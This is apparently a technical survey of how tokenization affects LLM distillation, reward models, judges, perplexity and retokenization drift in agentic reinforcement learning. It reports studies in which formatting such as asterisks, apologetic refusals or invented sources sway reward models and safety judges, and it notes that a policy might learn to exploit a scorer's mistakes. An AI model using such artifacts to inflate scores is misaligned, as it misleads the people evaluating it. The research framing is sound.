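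*CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) uses aligned spans, which are runs of teacher tokens and student tokens that start and end at the same characters. In the Swedish Navy sentence, GPT-2 and cl100k_base both have a boundary before the space at character 31, and their next shared boundary is at character 36. The aligned span is "␣1625", which is two tokens in GPT-2 and three in cl100k_base.

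The reward of an aligned span is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios between the student and a reference model. CTPD uses the teacher as the reference and trains on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It calculates an importance weight for each span from the teacher's tokens and multiplies the span's summed log-ratio by that weight. This has the same effect as copying an advantage, so the number of student tokens doesn't change the weight on the text.

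Even when the text is aligned, the teacher's and student's probabilities aren't fully comparable. Suppose the teacher has a single token for "harmless" and the student writes it as "harm" + "less". The student's probability for "harm" includes the cases where it continues to "harmless", while the teacher's mostly excludes them. The models can therefore assign different probabilities to the token "harm" even if they assign the same probability to every complete word.

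### Short continuations that both models can write

*SimCT* (2026) compares the teacher's and student's predictions over a list of possible continuations, not just the text that the student wrote. The list contains the tokens that both vocabularies share, plus the shortest stretches of text that begin and end at boundaries common to both tokenizations. If the teacher splits "happy" into "hap" + "py" and the student splits it into "ha" + "pp" + "y", no boundary inside the word matches, so the whole word becomes one unit.

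Each model's score for a unit is its average log-probability per token, and SimCT then normalizes the scores over the list. Averaging keeps units with many tokens from always scoring low, but it also makes the score depend on how many tokens each model splits the unit into. Suppose both models give "happy" a probability of 0.25, but the teacher splits it into two tokens and the student into three. Before normalization, the teacher's score corresponds to $0.25^{1/2} = 0.50$ and the student's to $0.25^{1/3} = 0.63$, so the scores differ even though the probabilities are equal. Still, in a test with one pair of models, averaging per token worked better than using the plain sum or averaging per byte.

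Phi-4-mini averaged 51.3% across two mathematics and two programming benchmarks before distillation. Distillation from Qwen2.5-7B raised the average to 52.0% when the comparison used only shared tokens, 53.9% with the best earlier method and 55.1% with SimCT. SimCT also had the highest average for the other two teacher-student pairs, by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

The low vocabulary overlap exaggerates how much feedback is lost, because models use some tokens much more often than others. In *SimCT*, shared tokens already covered an average of 95.6% of the teacher's next-token predictions, and the added units raised this to 99.5%. Merging the units into longer ones generally reduced the gains, because it hid the models' differences within each unit.

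### Dividing the credit after the text matches

Yang and colleagues treat matching the text and dividing the credit as separate problems. CAST first finds stretches of text that match across the tokenizers and splits the teacher's log-probability for each stretch evenly over the student's tokens. It then regroups these tokens into chunks of six. The advantage $A_g$ of a chunk $g$ is the sum of the teacher's log-probabilities for its tokens minus the sum of the student's. Each token $i$ receives a share $w_i$ of that advantage:

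$$w_i = \frac{u_i s_i}{\sum_{j \in g} u_j s_j}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{\delta_i + \epsilon_g}$$

Each token's share depends on the student's entropy $u_i$, since high-entropy tokens have more room to change, and on the smoothness $s_i$ of the teacher's scores. The variation $\delta_i$ is the average absolute difference between the teacher's score at token $i$ and its scores at the neighbouring tokens in the chunk. The constant $\epsilon_g$ is the larger of 0.1 and the chunk's mean variation.

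Take an invented chunk of three tokens with $A_g = -1.3$. The mean variation is 1, so $\epsilon_g = 1$.

| Token | Entropy $u$ | Teacher's log-probability | Variation $\delta$ | Smoothness $s$ | Share $w$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 69% | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 23% | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −2.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% | −0.1 |

An equal split would give each token −0.43. Instead, the third token gets the smallest penalty, although the teacher assigns it by far the lowest probability. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness does not measure whether the teacher is right. CAST preserves the total advantage but not the total gradient, so splitting a word into more tokens can still weaken the word's update.

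CAST assigns no advantage to tokens without a reliable match in the teacher's text. It instead applies a KL penalty to them, which keeps their probabilities close to what the student gave them before distillation.

With Qwen3-8B as teacher, CAST raised the average score over six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks to 47.22% for Mistral 7B and 43.87% for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores are 2.45 and 1.32 points above the best competing method. A control for Mistral kept the text matching, KL penalty and number of responses per prompt but gave every token in a chunk equal credit. It scored 45.07%, so CAST's weighting of tokens within chunks accounts for 2.15 points. Shuffling the weights within each chunk lowered the score to 44.17%, so the gain depends on which tokens get more credit.

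Over three training runs, CAST averaged 47.0% and equal credit 44.8%, with little variation between runs. The absolute scores are probably somewhat high, because Yang and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks. In a wider set of six runs, training collapsed in one run with CAST and three with equal credit.

In one sampled response, tokens that continued a word received 0.54 times the credit they would get under an equal split, digits and operators 0.30 times, and content words 1.53 times. This fits the idea that the model often has little to decide when it produces the later pieces of a word. The gain from uneven credit does not depend on the teacher and student having different tokenizers. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B, which has the same tokenizer, CAST scored 48.68% and equal credit 46.42%. That 2.26-point gain is about as large as the one for Mistral.

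## Do reward models, judges and metrics score the text or its tokens?

A reward model that gives a whole response one number reads the text through its own tokenizer. So does a judge model that answers "Yes" or "No", and its "Yes" is itself a token. Neither needs a way to match its tokenizer to the tokenizer of the model that wrote the response, as a teacher model does when it scores every token of a student's response. Metrics such as perplexity depend on tokens more directly, because their formulas divide by the number of tokens.

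### Every token in the vocabulary as an answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models by scoring every entry in each model's vocabulary as a complete answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers included word fragments, pieces of code and emoji, and there were about 256,000 for models derived from Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those derived from Meta's Llama 3 family. Nine of the models had 3 to 27 billion parameters and came from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion. The paper repeated the test once with "best" and once with "worst" in place of "greatest".

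Vocabularies contain many words in several forms, so the results show how much a word's form affects its score. The table gives scores from two of the models for the "greatest" prompt. Where a cell has two scores, they belong to tokens that differ only in a leading space.

| Answer | Gemma-based model, 2 billion | Llama-based model, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.562 | 3.250 |
| Love | 4.281 and 4.281 | 2.672 and 2.672 |
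| love | 4.344 and 4.312 | 2.281 and 2.281 |

A leading space made almost no difference to a token's score. Among the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens of these two models, scores with and without the space differ by at most 0.06, and many are identical. In the Gemma-based model, the two forms of "love" differ by 1/32. All of that model's scores above 4 are multiples of 1/32, so this is probably the smallest difference its number format could represent at that size.

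Capital letters mattered more. The Llama-based model scored "LOVE" 0.97 higher than "love", which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a 72% chance that a person would prefer the capitals. In the Gemma-based model, the largest gap between forms of the word was 0.28. Capitals did not always raise the score, since the Llama-based model scored "Opportunity" above "opportunity" but "freedom" above "Freedom".

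Readers can see capitals, however, so "LOVE" and "love" differ as texts as well as tokens. The leading space is a better test of token form because a reader would hardly notice it. But chat formatting often trims spaces from the ends of a message, and if it did so here, the reward model received the same token with or without the space. Every answer was also a single token, so the study can't show whether a word scores differently when the tokenizer splits it into pieces.

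Small changes to the text had much larger effects. Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of two or three tokens by repeatedly replacing tokens in a meaningless string. With the Gemma-based model, this search found "** LOVE **", which scored 9.05, about twice as much as "LOVE" alone. Chatbots use asterisks to mark bold text, so the model may have learned to associate them with good answers. Extra words can also lower a score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model scored "Rome" above "It is Rome" as an answer to a question about Italy's capital, although both are correct.

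The lowest scores seem to reflect what the models learned from their preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words about violence. The Llama-based model gave them mainly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse", but its second-lowest score went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that references to minority groups appear too often in the rejected answers of the training data, so the models learn to mark down the words themselves.

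### Do reward models favour common words?

Christian and colleagues report that reward models overvalue frequent tokens. They measured frequency using a list of words in written and spoken English, not counts of tokens in training data. The table shows how many of the ten models scored more common words significantly higher.

| Prompt | Before controlling for sentiment | After controlling for sentiment |
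|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Controlling for sentiment is necessary because positive words tend to be more common in English, and a positive word is usually a better answer to "What is the best thing ever?" Sentiment explains much of the association for "best" and some of it for "greatest", but not for "worst". Part of the drop may reflect a smaller sample, because the sentiment ratings cover only some of the words.

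Token count cannot explain the remaining preference for common words, because every answer had one token. But frequency determines which words get a token of their own, so the comparison leaves out rare words that the tokenizer splits. Common words may also be better answers in ways that a sentiment rating misses. The preference is only a tendency, since the Gemma-based model scored "felicity" above "love", and "sonder", a word coined in 2012, above "wonder".

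Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the base model, which learned how common words are before it was trained on human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports the broader idea that base models pass on their biases to reward models. It ranks tokens by how much more strongly Llama 3.2 3B favours them than Gemma 2 does. For all three sizes of Gemma 2, "Freedom" ranks first and "Love" ranks last. The two reward models above differ in the same way, since the Llama-based model scores "freedom" highest and the Gemma-based model scores "LOVE" highest.

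The same ranking shows why token probabilities and reward scores are hard to compare. The tokens "Wis" and "Lib", presumably the first pieces of "Wisdom" and "Liberty", are near the Llama end. A language model's probability for "Wis" covers every answer that begins with that token, while a reward model scores "Wis" as a complete answer.

### When the reward model has its own tokenizer

*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing reward models, notes that a reward model outputs a single number with no token attached. That output therefore doesn't have to match the policy's vocabulary.

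The input does need converting. If the policy uses tokenizer A and the reward model uses tokenizer B, the training software decodes the policy's token sequence $v$ into text and encodes the text again with B. Leaving out the prompt, the reward is

$$r(v) = R\big(\tau_B(\kappa_A(v))\big)$$

where $\kappa_A$ decodes, $\tau_B$ encodes and $R$ is the reward model. A policy with GPT-2's tokenizer might write the year in the Swedish Navy sentence as "␣16" + "25", while a reward model with cl100k_base would receive "␣" + "162" + "5".

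The reward model therefore never receives the policy's own segmentation, and any two token sequences that decode to the same text get the same reward. With the toy vocabulary, "hug" + "s" and "h" + "ug" + "s" would score exactly the same. A policy can't earn a higher reward by splitting words in unusual ways, but the reward doesn't discourage it either. If the policy happens to sample "h" + "ug" + "s" in a good response, training makes those three tokens more likely. Only the KL penalty discourages this drift. (Encoding the text again is safe for computing a reward, but can cause errors if the software also does it before updating the policy.)

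The reward model's tokenizer can still affect the accuracy of its scores. If the tokenizer splits long numbers in a way that makes them hard to compare, the reward model will score answers with long numbers less accurately, whichever policy wrote them.

Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *MASPRM* that scoring across tokenizers can work well. In their system, several copies of a language model solve a problem together in roles such as planner, solver and verifier. A scoring model rates the transcript after each message, and a search procedure uses the ratings to choose which messages to build on. The researchers trained a scorer based on Qwen2.5-7B on transcripts written by Qwen2.5-1.5B, then used it without retraining to rate transcripts written by Llama 3.2 3B.

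The table compares this scorer with a search guided by the writing model's own probabilities. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen writes, own probabilities | Qwen writes, trained scorer | Llama writes, own probabilities | Llama writes, trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.5 | 82.9 | 64.1 | 75.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.5 | 51.8 | 43.4 | 52.1 |
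| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.5 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 36.5 | 45.5 | 37.4 | 46.1 |

On three of the benchmarks, the scorer helped Llama almost as much as it helped Qwen. On GSM8K, its benefit was 20.4 points for Qwen but 11.2 for Llama. The tokenizer may have contributed to that difference, but Llama and Qwen also differ in size, architecture and training data.

The test was also easier than reinforcement learning in some ways. The scorer rated complete messages, so it never had to judge a partial word. It chose only between messages that Llama had already written, whereas a policy in training would keep changing in response to the scores and might learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

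### Judges that answer with one token

A judge model can give its verdict in a single token, and the probability of that token can serve as a score. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, use this method to check images against safety rules. They divide each rule into simple conditions and ask the judge whether the image meets each one, "Yes" or "No". The score for a condition is

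$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The obvious cutoff of 0.5 can fail badly. When InternVL2-76B, an open model that accepts images, judged whether images showed visible, bloody injuries that indicate imminent death, it gave scores below 0.5 to a large fraction of the images that did. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to a language prior, meaning that the wording of the question makes "Yes" unlikely before the model takes the image into account.

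To correct for the prior, they ask the same question without the image and call the resulting score $s_0$. The condition counts as unmet if $s$ is below $0.7s_0$ and as met if $s$ is above $0.8 + 0.2s_0$. If $s_0$ is 0.2, these cutoffs are 0.14 and 0.84. Scores between the cutoffs lead to further checks, including one that compares the original image with a copy that lacks its central object and another that asks the judge to reason in writing before it answers. With the example cutoffs, an image that scores 0.4 would get these further checks, whereas a simple cutoff of 0.5 would fail it.

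The researchers tested the method on about 1,400 generated images, half of which broke a rule and half of which nearly did. With the smaller InternVL2-8B, accuracy was 87.4% with the full method and 66.6% without the corrected token probabilities. The latter test removed that whole stage, so the 20.8-point gain can't be attributed to subtracting $s_0$ alone.

The score also depends on which tokens count as "Yes". A vocabulary may have separate entries for "Yes", "yes" and " Yes". Suppose a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3, "yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.4. If only the capitalised form counts, the score is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. If both forms count, it is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the verdict changes. Subtracting $s_0$ helps if the preference for one form is the same with and without the image, but adding up the probabilities of the forms is more direct.

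The ratio can also clearly favour one answer when neither is likely. Probabilities of 0.02 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "No" give a score of 0.67, although the other 97% is on other tokens, such as the first word of an explanation. If a tokenizer splits a label such as "unsafe" into two pieces, the first piece might also begin other words, so the score should use the probability of the whole label.

### Wording that changes a safety verdict

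Judges that compare two written answers have different weaknesses. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judge models from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of answers to 576 safety-related prompts. They changed features of the answers that should not affect safety, which they call artifacts.

They measured the effects with two tests. In the tie test, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict was a tie. The result is the altered copy's share of wins minus the original's. The second test used answers from two different models and measured how much altering one model's answers changed that model's win rate. Positive figures mean that judges favoured the altered answer or, for position, the answer they read first.

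| Artifact | Tie test, range over judges (percentage points) | Change in win rate, range over judges (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic refusal before an otherwise unchanged answer | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Order of the two answers | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Invented authoritative source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording with the same meaning | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of further help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

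The apology had the largest effect in the tie test, where nine of the 11 judges favoured it by at least 39 points. GPT-4 Turbo favoured it by 97 points, while Command R Plus almost always recognised the tie. The effects were smaller when the two answers differed, but a shift of 15 points could still reverse a comparison between two similar models. Judges that agreed more with human raters were not necessarily less sensitive to artifacts. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

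Reward models are sensitive to surface features too. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 11 judges that write their verdicts and seven reward models on general preference data. They measured how often adding a misleading feature, such as a confident tone or attractive formatting, made a correct verdict wrong. The rates were 10% to 42% for the judges and 11% to 27% for the reward models. Formatting alone reversed 20% to 50% of the reward models' correct verdicts, which fits the high score for "** LOVE **".

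Some of those reversals are noise. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two most robust reward models, the changes made 288 correct verdicts wrong but also 243 wrong verdicts correct. Accuracy on unaltered answers was again a poor predictor of robustness. Another Llama-based reward model had the same 83% accuracy as the Skywork model, but the changes reversed 23% of its correct verdicts, compared with 11% for the Skywork model.

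These experiments all changed the wording, its presentation or the order of the answers, so they do not measure the effect of tokenization. Changing only the token boundaries can also change a safety classification.

### Perplexity depends on the tokenizer

Perplexity is a common measure of how well a language model predicts text. It starts from the model's total loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the text has $N$ tokens and $C$ characters, then

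$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}, \qquad \text{bits per character} = \frac{L}{C \ln 2}$$

One tokenizer might split a 100-character text into 20 tokens and another into 27. If two models with these tokenizers give the text the same probability, they predict it equally well, but their perplexities are very different.

| Quantity | 20 tokens | 27 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 60 nats | 60 nats |
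| Loss per token | 3.00 nats | 2.22 nats |
| Perplexity | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Bits per character | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Perplexity can even rank two models in the wrong order. If the model with 27 tokens had a total loss of 70 nats, it would predict the text less well than the other model. Its perplexity would still be lower (13.4 compared with 20.1), but its bits per character would be higher (1.01 compared with 0.87), correctly ranking it as worse. Training curves that plot loss per token have the same problem.

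Bits per byte is calculated the same way, but divides by the number of bytes. In the common UTF-8 encoding, an English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two and most Chinese characters take three. A loss of 60 nats on a hundred three-byte Chinese characters is therefore 0.87 bits per character but 0.29 bits per byte. Either unit works for comparing two tokenizers on the same text. Comparing results across languages is harder because languages also differ in how much meaning a character or byte conveys.

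Neither unit removes every effect of tokenization. Evaluations normally use only the canonical token sequence, so they slightly overstate the loss. Chirkova and colleagues estimated that the difference is usually no more than 0.5%. Older tokenizers that replace unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" marker cause a bigger problem, because the model only has to predict the marker, not the original characters.

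### Length and multiple-choice answers

Some multiple-choice tests take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Splitting an option into more tokens does not by itself change its total log-probability. But the total tends to favour short options, because every extra word lowers it. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing by length, and the result can depend on the unit they choose.

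Suppose a model gives the two options below the same total log-probabilities under two tokenizers, and that only option B splits differently.

| Quantity | Option A | Option B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −6.0 | −7.0 | A |
| Per character (15 each) | −0.40 | −0.47 | A |
| Per token, first tokenizer (3 and 3 tokens) | −2.00 | −2.33 | A |
| Per token, second tokenizer (3 and 4 tokens) | −2.00 | −1.75 | B |

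The extra token changes the answer from A to B, although the text and its probability are the same. As with the scores in *SimCT*, averaging per token favours text that the tokenizer splits into more pieces. Yazdani and colleagues guided their comparison searches with probabilities that were also averaged per token, so these had the same bias.

Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this dependence on the tokenizer, but the score still depends on wording. An option that ends in a long, predictable phrase gets a better average than one that states only the essential fact. Evaluators can avoid the length problem by labelling the options A to D and comparing the probabilities of the letters. But the score then depends on single answer tokens, as it does for judges that answer "Yes" or "No", and on whether the evaluator uses "A" or " A" with a leading space.

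A third method is to let the model write its answer and then check the text. Yazdani and colleagues extracted the final answer from each solution, then checked whether it matched the correct option letter or was within 0.001 of the correct number. Tokenization can still affect what the model writes, but the scoring depends only on the text.

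## What goes wrong when sampled text is tokenized again before training?

Decoding a response and encoding it again can produce tokens that the policy didn't choose, which is called retokenization drift. This causes errors when the trainer updates the policy on the new tokens, but does no harm when a reward model scores them. Drift mostly affects agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a database, over several turns. The program around an agent, called its harness, runs the tools and usually exchanges text with the model instead of tokens.

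### One tool call on its way to the trainer

The standard example comes from *No More Retokenization Drift*, an October 2025 post by the teams behind vLLM, a program for running language models, and Agent Lightning, a Microsoft framework for training agents. A policy writes "HAVING" as "H" + "AVING", but the trainer later receives "HAV" + "ING". HAVING is a keyword in the database language SQL, so an agent might use it in a database query.

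1. The inference software samples tokens from the policy, including "H" and then "AVING".
2. It decodes them into text, which keeps no trace of the boundary inside "HAVING".
3. A parser finds the tool call in the text and stores the tool's name and arguments as structured data. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the conversation.
4. Before the next turn, a chat template turns the list of messages back into one string, with markers between the speakers. It writes the tool call out again from the structured data.
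5. The tokenizer encodes this string, and "HAVING" becomes "HAV" + "ING".

A trainer that uses the tokens from the last step adjusts choices the policy did not make. Suppose the policy gave "HAV" a probability of 0.9 and "H" 0.05, the query succeeded, and the response had an advantage of +1. The table shows how much a gradient step changes each token's logit, before multiplying by the learning rate.

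| Token | Trainer uses "H" + "AVING" | Trainer uses "HAV" + "ING" |
|---|---|---|
| H | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| HAV | −0.90 | +0.10 |

The second update makes "H", the token the policy actually chose, less likely even though the response succeeded. After a failed response, the signs reverse and training makes "H" more likely, even though it was part of the failed response.

When a word is tokenized differently, the probabilities of later tokens can change too. Each token's probability depends on everything before it, so the trainer evaluates all the later tokens after a context that did not occur during sampling. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a post about the training framework Miles, warns that the resulting probabilities can differ a lot from those during sampling, even when the weights are identical.

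### Why importance ratios cannot repair the update

PPO's importance ratio normally corrects for the difference between the policy that wrote a response and the policy after some training. For a sampled sequence $v$, it is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(v_t \mid x, v_1, \dots, v_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v_t \mid x, v_1, \dots, v_{t-1})}$$

Both probabilities must be for the same token after the same context. If the trainer has a re-encoded sequence $u$ but divides by the probabilities stored during sampling, it computes

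$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u_t \mid x, u_1, \dots, u_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v_t \mid x, v_1, \dots, v_{t-1})}$$

Before any training, every ratio should be 1. In the example, the first ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, because it compares the probability of "HAV" with that of "H". If the advantage is positive, PPO clips this ratio and the token contributes no gradient to the update. If the advantage is negative, PPO doesn't clip high ratios, so the penalty is 18 times too strong.

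The two sequences can also have different lengths. In LMSYS's example, a policy samples "Hel" + "lo" and the tokenizer re-encodes the word as the single token "Hello". That token now has two stored probabilities, so every later token is matched with the probability of the token before it. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes training runs that stop with a shape-mismatch error, which at least alerts the developer.

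Another option is to recompute the old probabilities on the re-encoded tokens. The ratio then starts at exactly 1 and nothing looks wrong, but its denominator is no longer the probability of the tokens the policy sampled.

A valid correction does exist if the text itself hasn't changed. The trainer receives $u$ whenever the policy writes the same text in any split, so the correct weight for the whole response is

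$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u \mid x)}{\sum_{v:\ \kappa(v)=\kappa(u)} \pi_{\text{old}}(v \mid x)}$$

The denominator sums over all tokenizations of a text, which nobody can compute for a response of realistic length. It also can't be split into one independent ratio per token. This supports vLLM's statement that token-level importance sampling cannot correct for drift.

### Three sources of drift

"HAVING" illustrates the first source, non-unique segmentation, where the text stays the same but the token boundaries change. This also happens when one program encodes pieces of text separately and another joins them before encoding. In an example from hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, the opening bracket of a prompt marker is token 518 if the software encodes the pieces separately and token 29961 if it joins them first.

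The second source is the tool call, which the software converts to structured data and then back to text. In LMSYS's example, a policy writes `{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"ls"}}` without spaces, and the template adds a space after every colon and comma, which changes the tokens. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), which introduces a library for converting conversations to tokens, describes a parser that reads "false" as a logical value and a template that then prints it as "False".

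Chat templates are the third source. The inference software and the trainer may use different templates for the same model, and even a single template can change earlier turns. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. Some harnesses present terminal output as a user message, so each command the model runs can delete reasoning it sampled earlier.

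The second and third sources, re-applying a template and rewriting a tool call, usually change the text as well as the tokens. Dong and Qin constructed cases of both and compared the text before and after. It stayed the same in two of the six template cases and none of the nine tool-call cases. Only non-unique segmentation is therefore purely a tokenization effect, although all three are usually called retokenization drift.

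### How automatic repair hides mistakes

Some parsers fix malformed tool calls before running them. Suppose a policy omits the closing brace of a call, the parser adds it, and the task succeeds. The reward is 1, as if the call had been correct.

If the trainer re-encodes the repaired text after a successful task, it raises the probability of a brace that the policy never generated. This may teach the right syntax by accident, but after a failed task it would make the correct brace less likely. Neither update penalizes the missing brace. vLLM warns that training then cannot remove such errors.

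Keeping the sampled tokens doesn't solve this problem by itself. The model would then be trained on the malformed call with a positive advantage, which would reinforce the mistake. Developers also need to either check the format before the repair and include the result in the reward, or turn the repair off during training.

Harnesses can make similar changes. Prime Intellect found that a repair function in the coding agent opencode could rewrite the tool name "Bash" as "bash". The company recommends leaving the sampled history unchanged and recording any deliberate change as a separate event.

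### Different probabilities for the same tokens

Even when every token is preserved, training can go wrong in a similar way because of numerical training-inference mismatch, which is separate from drift. Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same tokens under the same weights. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the result of adding rounded numbers depends on the order of the additions, and the two programs add them in different orders.

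*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch by comparing vLLM with VeXact, inference software whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. In experiments using REINFORCE on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the training reward with vLLM fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753. The difference in log-probability between vLLM and the trainer was small for most tokens, but in a related run with a smaller model it came close to 1 for a few tokens, meaning that the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

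Token-by-token correction is possible here, because both programs evaluate the same token after the same context. The trainer can multiply each token's loss by

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(v_t \mid x, v_1, \dots, v_{t-1})}{\pi^{\text{inference}}_{\text{old}}(v_t \mid x, v_1, \dots, v_{t-1})}$$

In GRPO runs on a smaller model, capping this ratio and discarding responses with a large total mismatch gave results close to those with VeXact.

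Mixture-of-experts models can also process a token with different parameters in training than in sampling. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives an example in which a token goes to experts 2 and 7 during sampling but to 2 and 8 during training. The update then changes expert 8, which did not help produce the token, and misses expert 7. One remedy is to record the router's choices during sampling and reuse them in training.

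### Keeping the sampled tokens

Developers avoid drift by following a rule called token-in, token-out. The inference software receives and returns tokens, and the trainer uses those same tokens. Hugging Face states the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The training software keeps one list of tokens for each episode. It decodes each response only to find and run tool calls, then encodes the tool's result and appends those tokens to the list. A mask marks which tokens the policy generated, so the update ignores the tool's output.

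Most harnesses use chat interfaces that previously returned only text. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can also return the token IDs of the prompt and the response. *ProRL Agent* (2026) stores tokens as the main record throughout training, and *Polar* (2026) copies the policy's tokens directly from the inference responses.

The tool's result still needs the template's markers. Hugging Face's method applies the template to a dummy conversation with and without a tool result, and appends the difference. This works only if adding the result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and 18 met this condition. Qwen3 failed because its template puts an empty reasoning block in an assistant message only if that message is the last one. Changing one line of the template fixed the problem.

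Prime Intellect found dummy conversations less reliable, because a template can depend on the whole conversation. Its earlier software also went back to re-encoding whenever a response reached its length limit without an end marker. Prime Intellect now writes a separate converter for each model family, which Hugging Face considers unnecessary for developers who control the inference software. They disagree partly because Hugging Face assumes the episode ends when a response reaches the length limit, so there is no next turn to build.

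### Why storing the tokens may not be enough

Storing the sampled tokens protects the update only if the policy also receives them as context on the next turn. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with restoring them afterwards. Suppose the policy writes "H" + "AVING", but the harness's next request contains "HAV" + "ING", and the policy generates its second response from that context. If the trainer restores "H" + "AVING" in the history, the first response again matches what the policy sampled, but the second now follows a context that the policy did not see.

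In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent that can make more than 300 tool calls per task. Their software restores the sampled tokens when the next prompt contains a re-encoded version of them. An audit of 1,402 samples found no drift among the tokens that the update trains on. The audit shows that the repair worked, but it doesn't measure how often drift would occur without the repair, and it doesn't cover the contexts that He and colleagues are concerned about.

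Matching the stored history to a new request can also fail. Some harnesses change their own messages slightly, so Miles lets developers choose how strictly to compare them. The loosest built-in setting ignores tool calls, so two messages with the same visible text count as identical even if they contain different tool calls. The trainer may then keep a call that is no longer in the agent's history, without warning.

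He et al. instead start a new training sample wherever the tokens stop matching. Every response then keeps its true context, but the trainer has to process the earlier text again for each sample. Prime Intellect calculates that if a five-turn episode is split at every turn, the trainer processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 turns instead of 5.

When a shifted token boundary breaks up an episode, it can also change the advantage for the whole episode. Suppose one attempt succeeds with a reward of 1 and becomes three samples, while another fails with a reward of 0 and remains one sample. The average reward is 0.5 over attempts but 0.75 over samples. Using the average over samples lowers the advantage of the success from 0.5 to 0.25 and that of the failure from −0.5 to −0.75 (before dividing by the standard deviation).

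He and colleagues recommend computing advantages with averages over attempts instead of samples. In their coding experiment, this change on its own did not help: the best validation reward was 33.1%, compared with 35.0% for averages over samples. It rose to 38.2% when they also gave each attempt equal weight in the loss. Only 36% of attempts remained a single sample. Drift may have split some of the others, but a harness can also split an attempt by summarizing its history or starting subagents.

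No storage method can preserve a history that the harness has deliberately replaced with a summary. Hugging Face handles this by treating everything up to the last such change as a prompt and training only on what follows. If the summary comes late, this can leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

### How common is drift, and how much harm does it do?

Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded 2,048 responses in each of 12 settings. The table shows the percentage of responses whose tokens changed while the text stayed the same.

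| Model | Three-digit addition | School mathematics | School mathematics, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In every setting, at most 0.08% of the tokens changed. Of the 274 places where the tokens differed, re-encoding merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65 and split tokens in 8.

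These were single responses of up to 200 tokens, but LMSYS puts a typical software task at 30 to 50 turns. If each of 50 turns independently had a 0.39% chance of drift, 18% of episodes would contain drift. At 5.18% per turn, 93% would. Tool calls and templates would add more drift, so it could affect many agent episodes even if it changes few tokens.

It is much less clear how much this harms training. Dong and Qin found large changes in single updates, but they split at least 3% of the tokens, nearly 40 times the highest rate in their audit. Real re-encoding also mostly merges tokens instead of splitting them. The changes to the updates partly pointed in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could add up over training. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), their similarity was 0.145 with a third of the tokens split but only 0.026 with 3% split, which is close to the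 noise.

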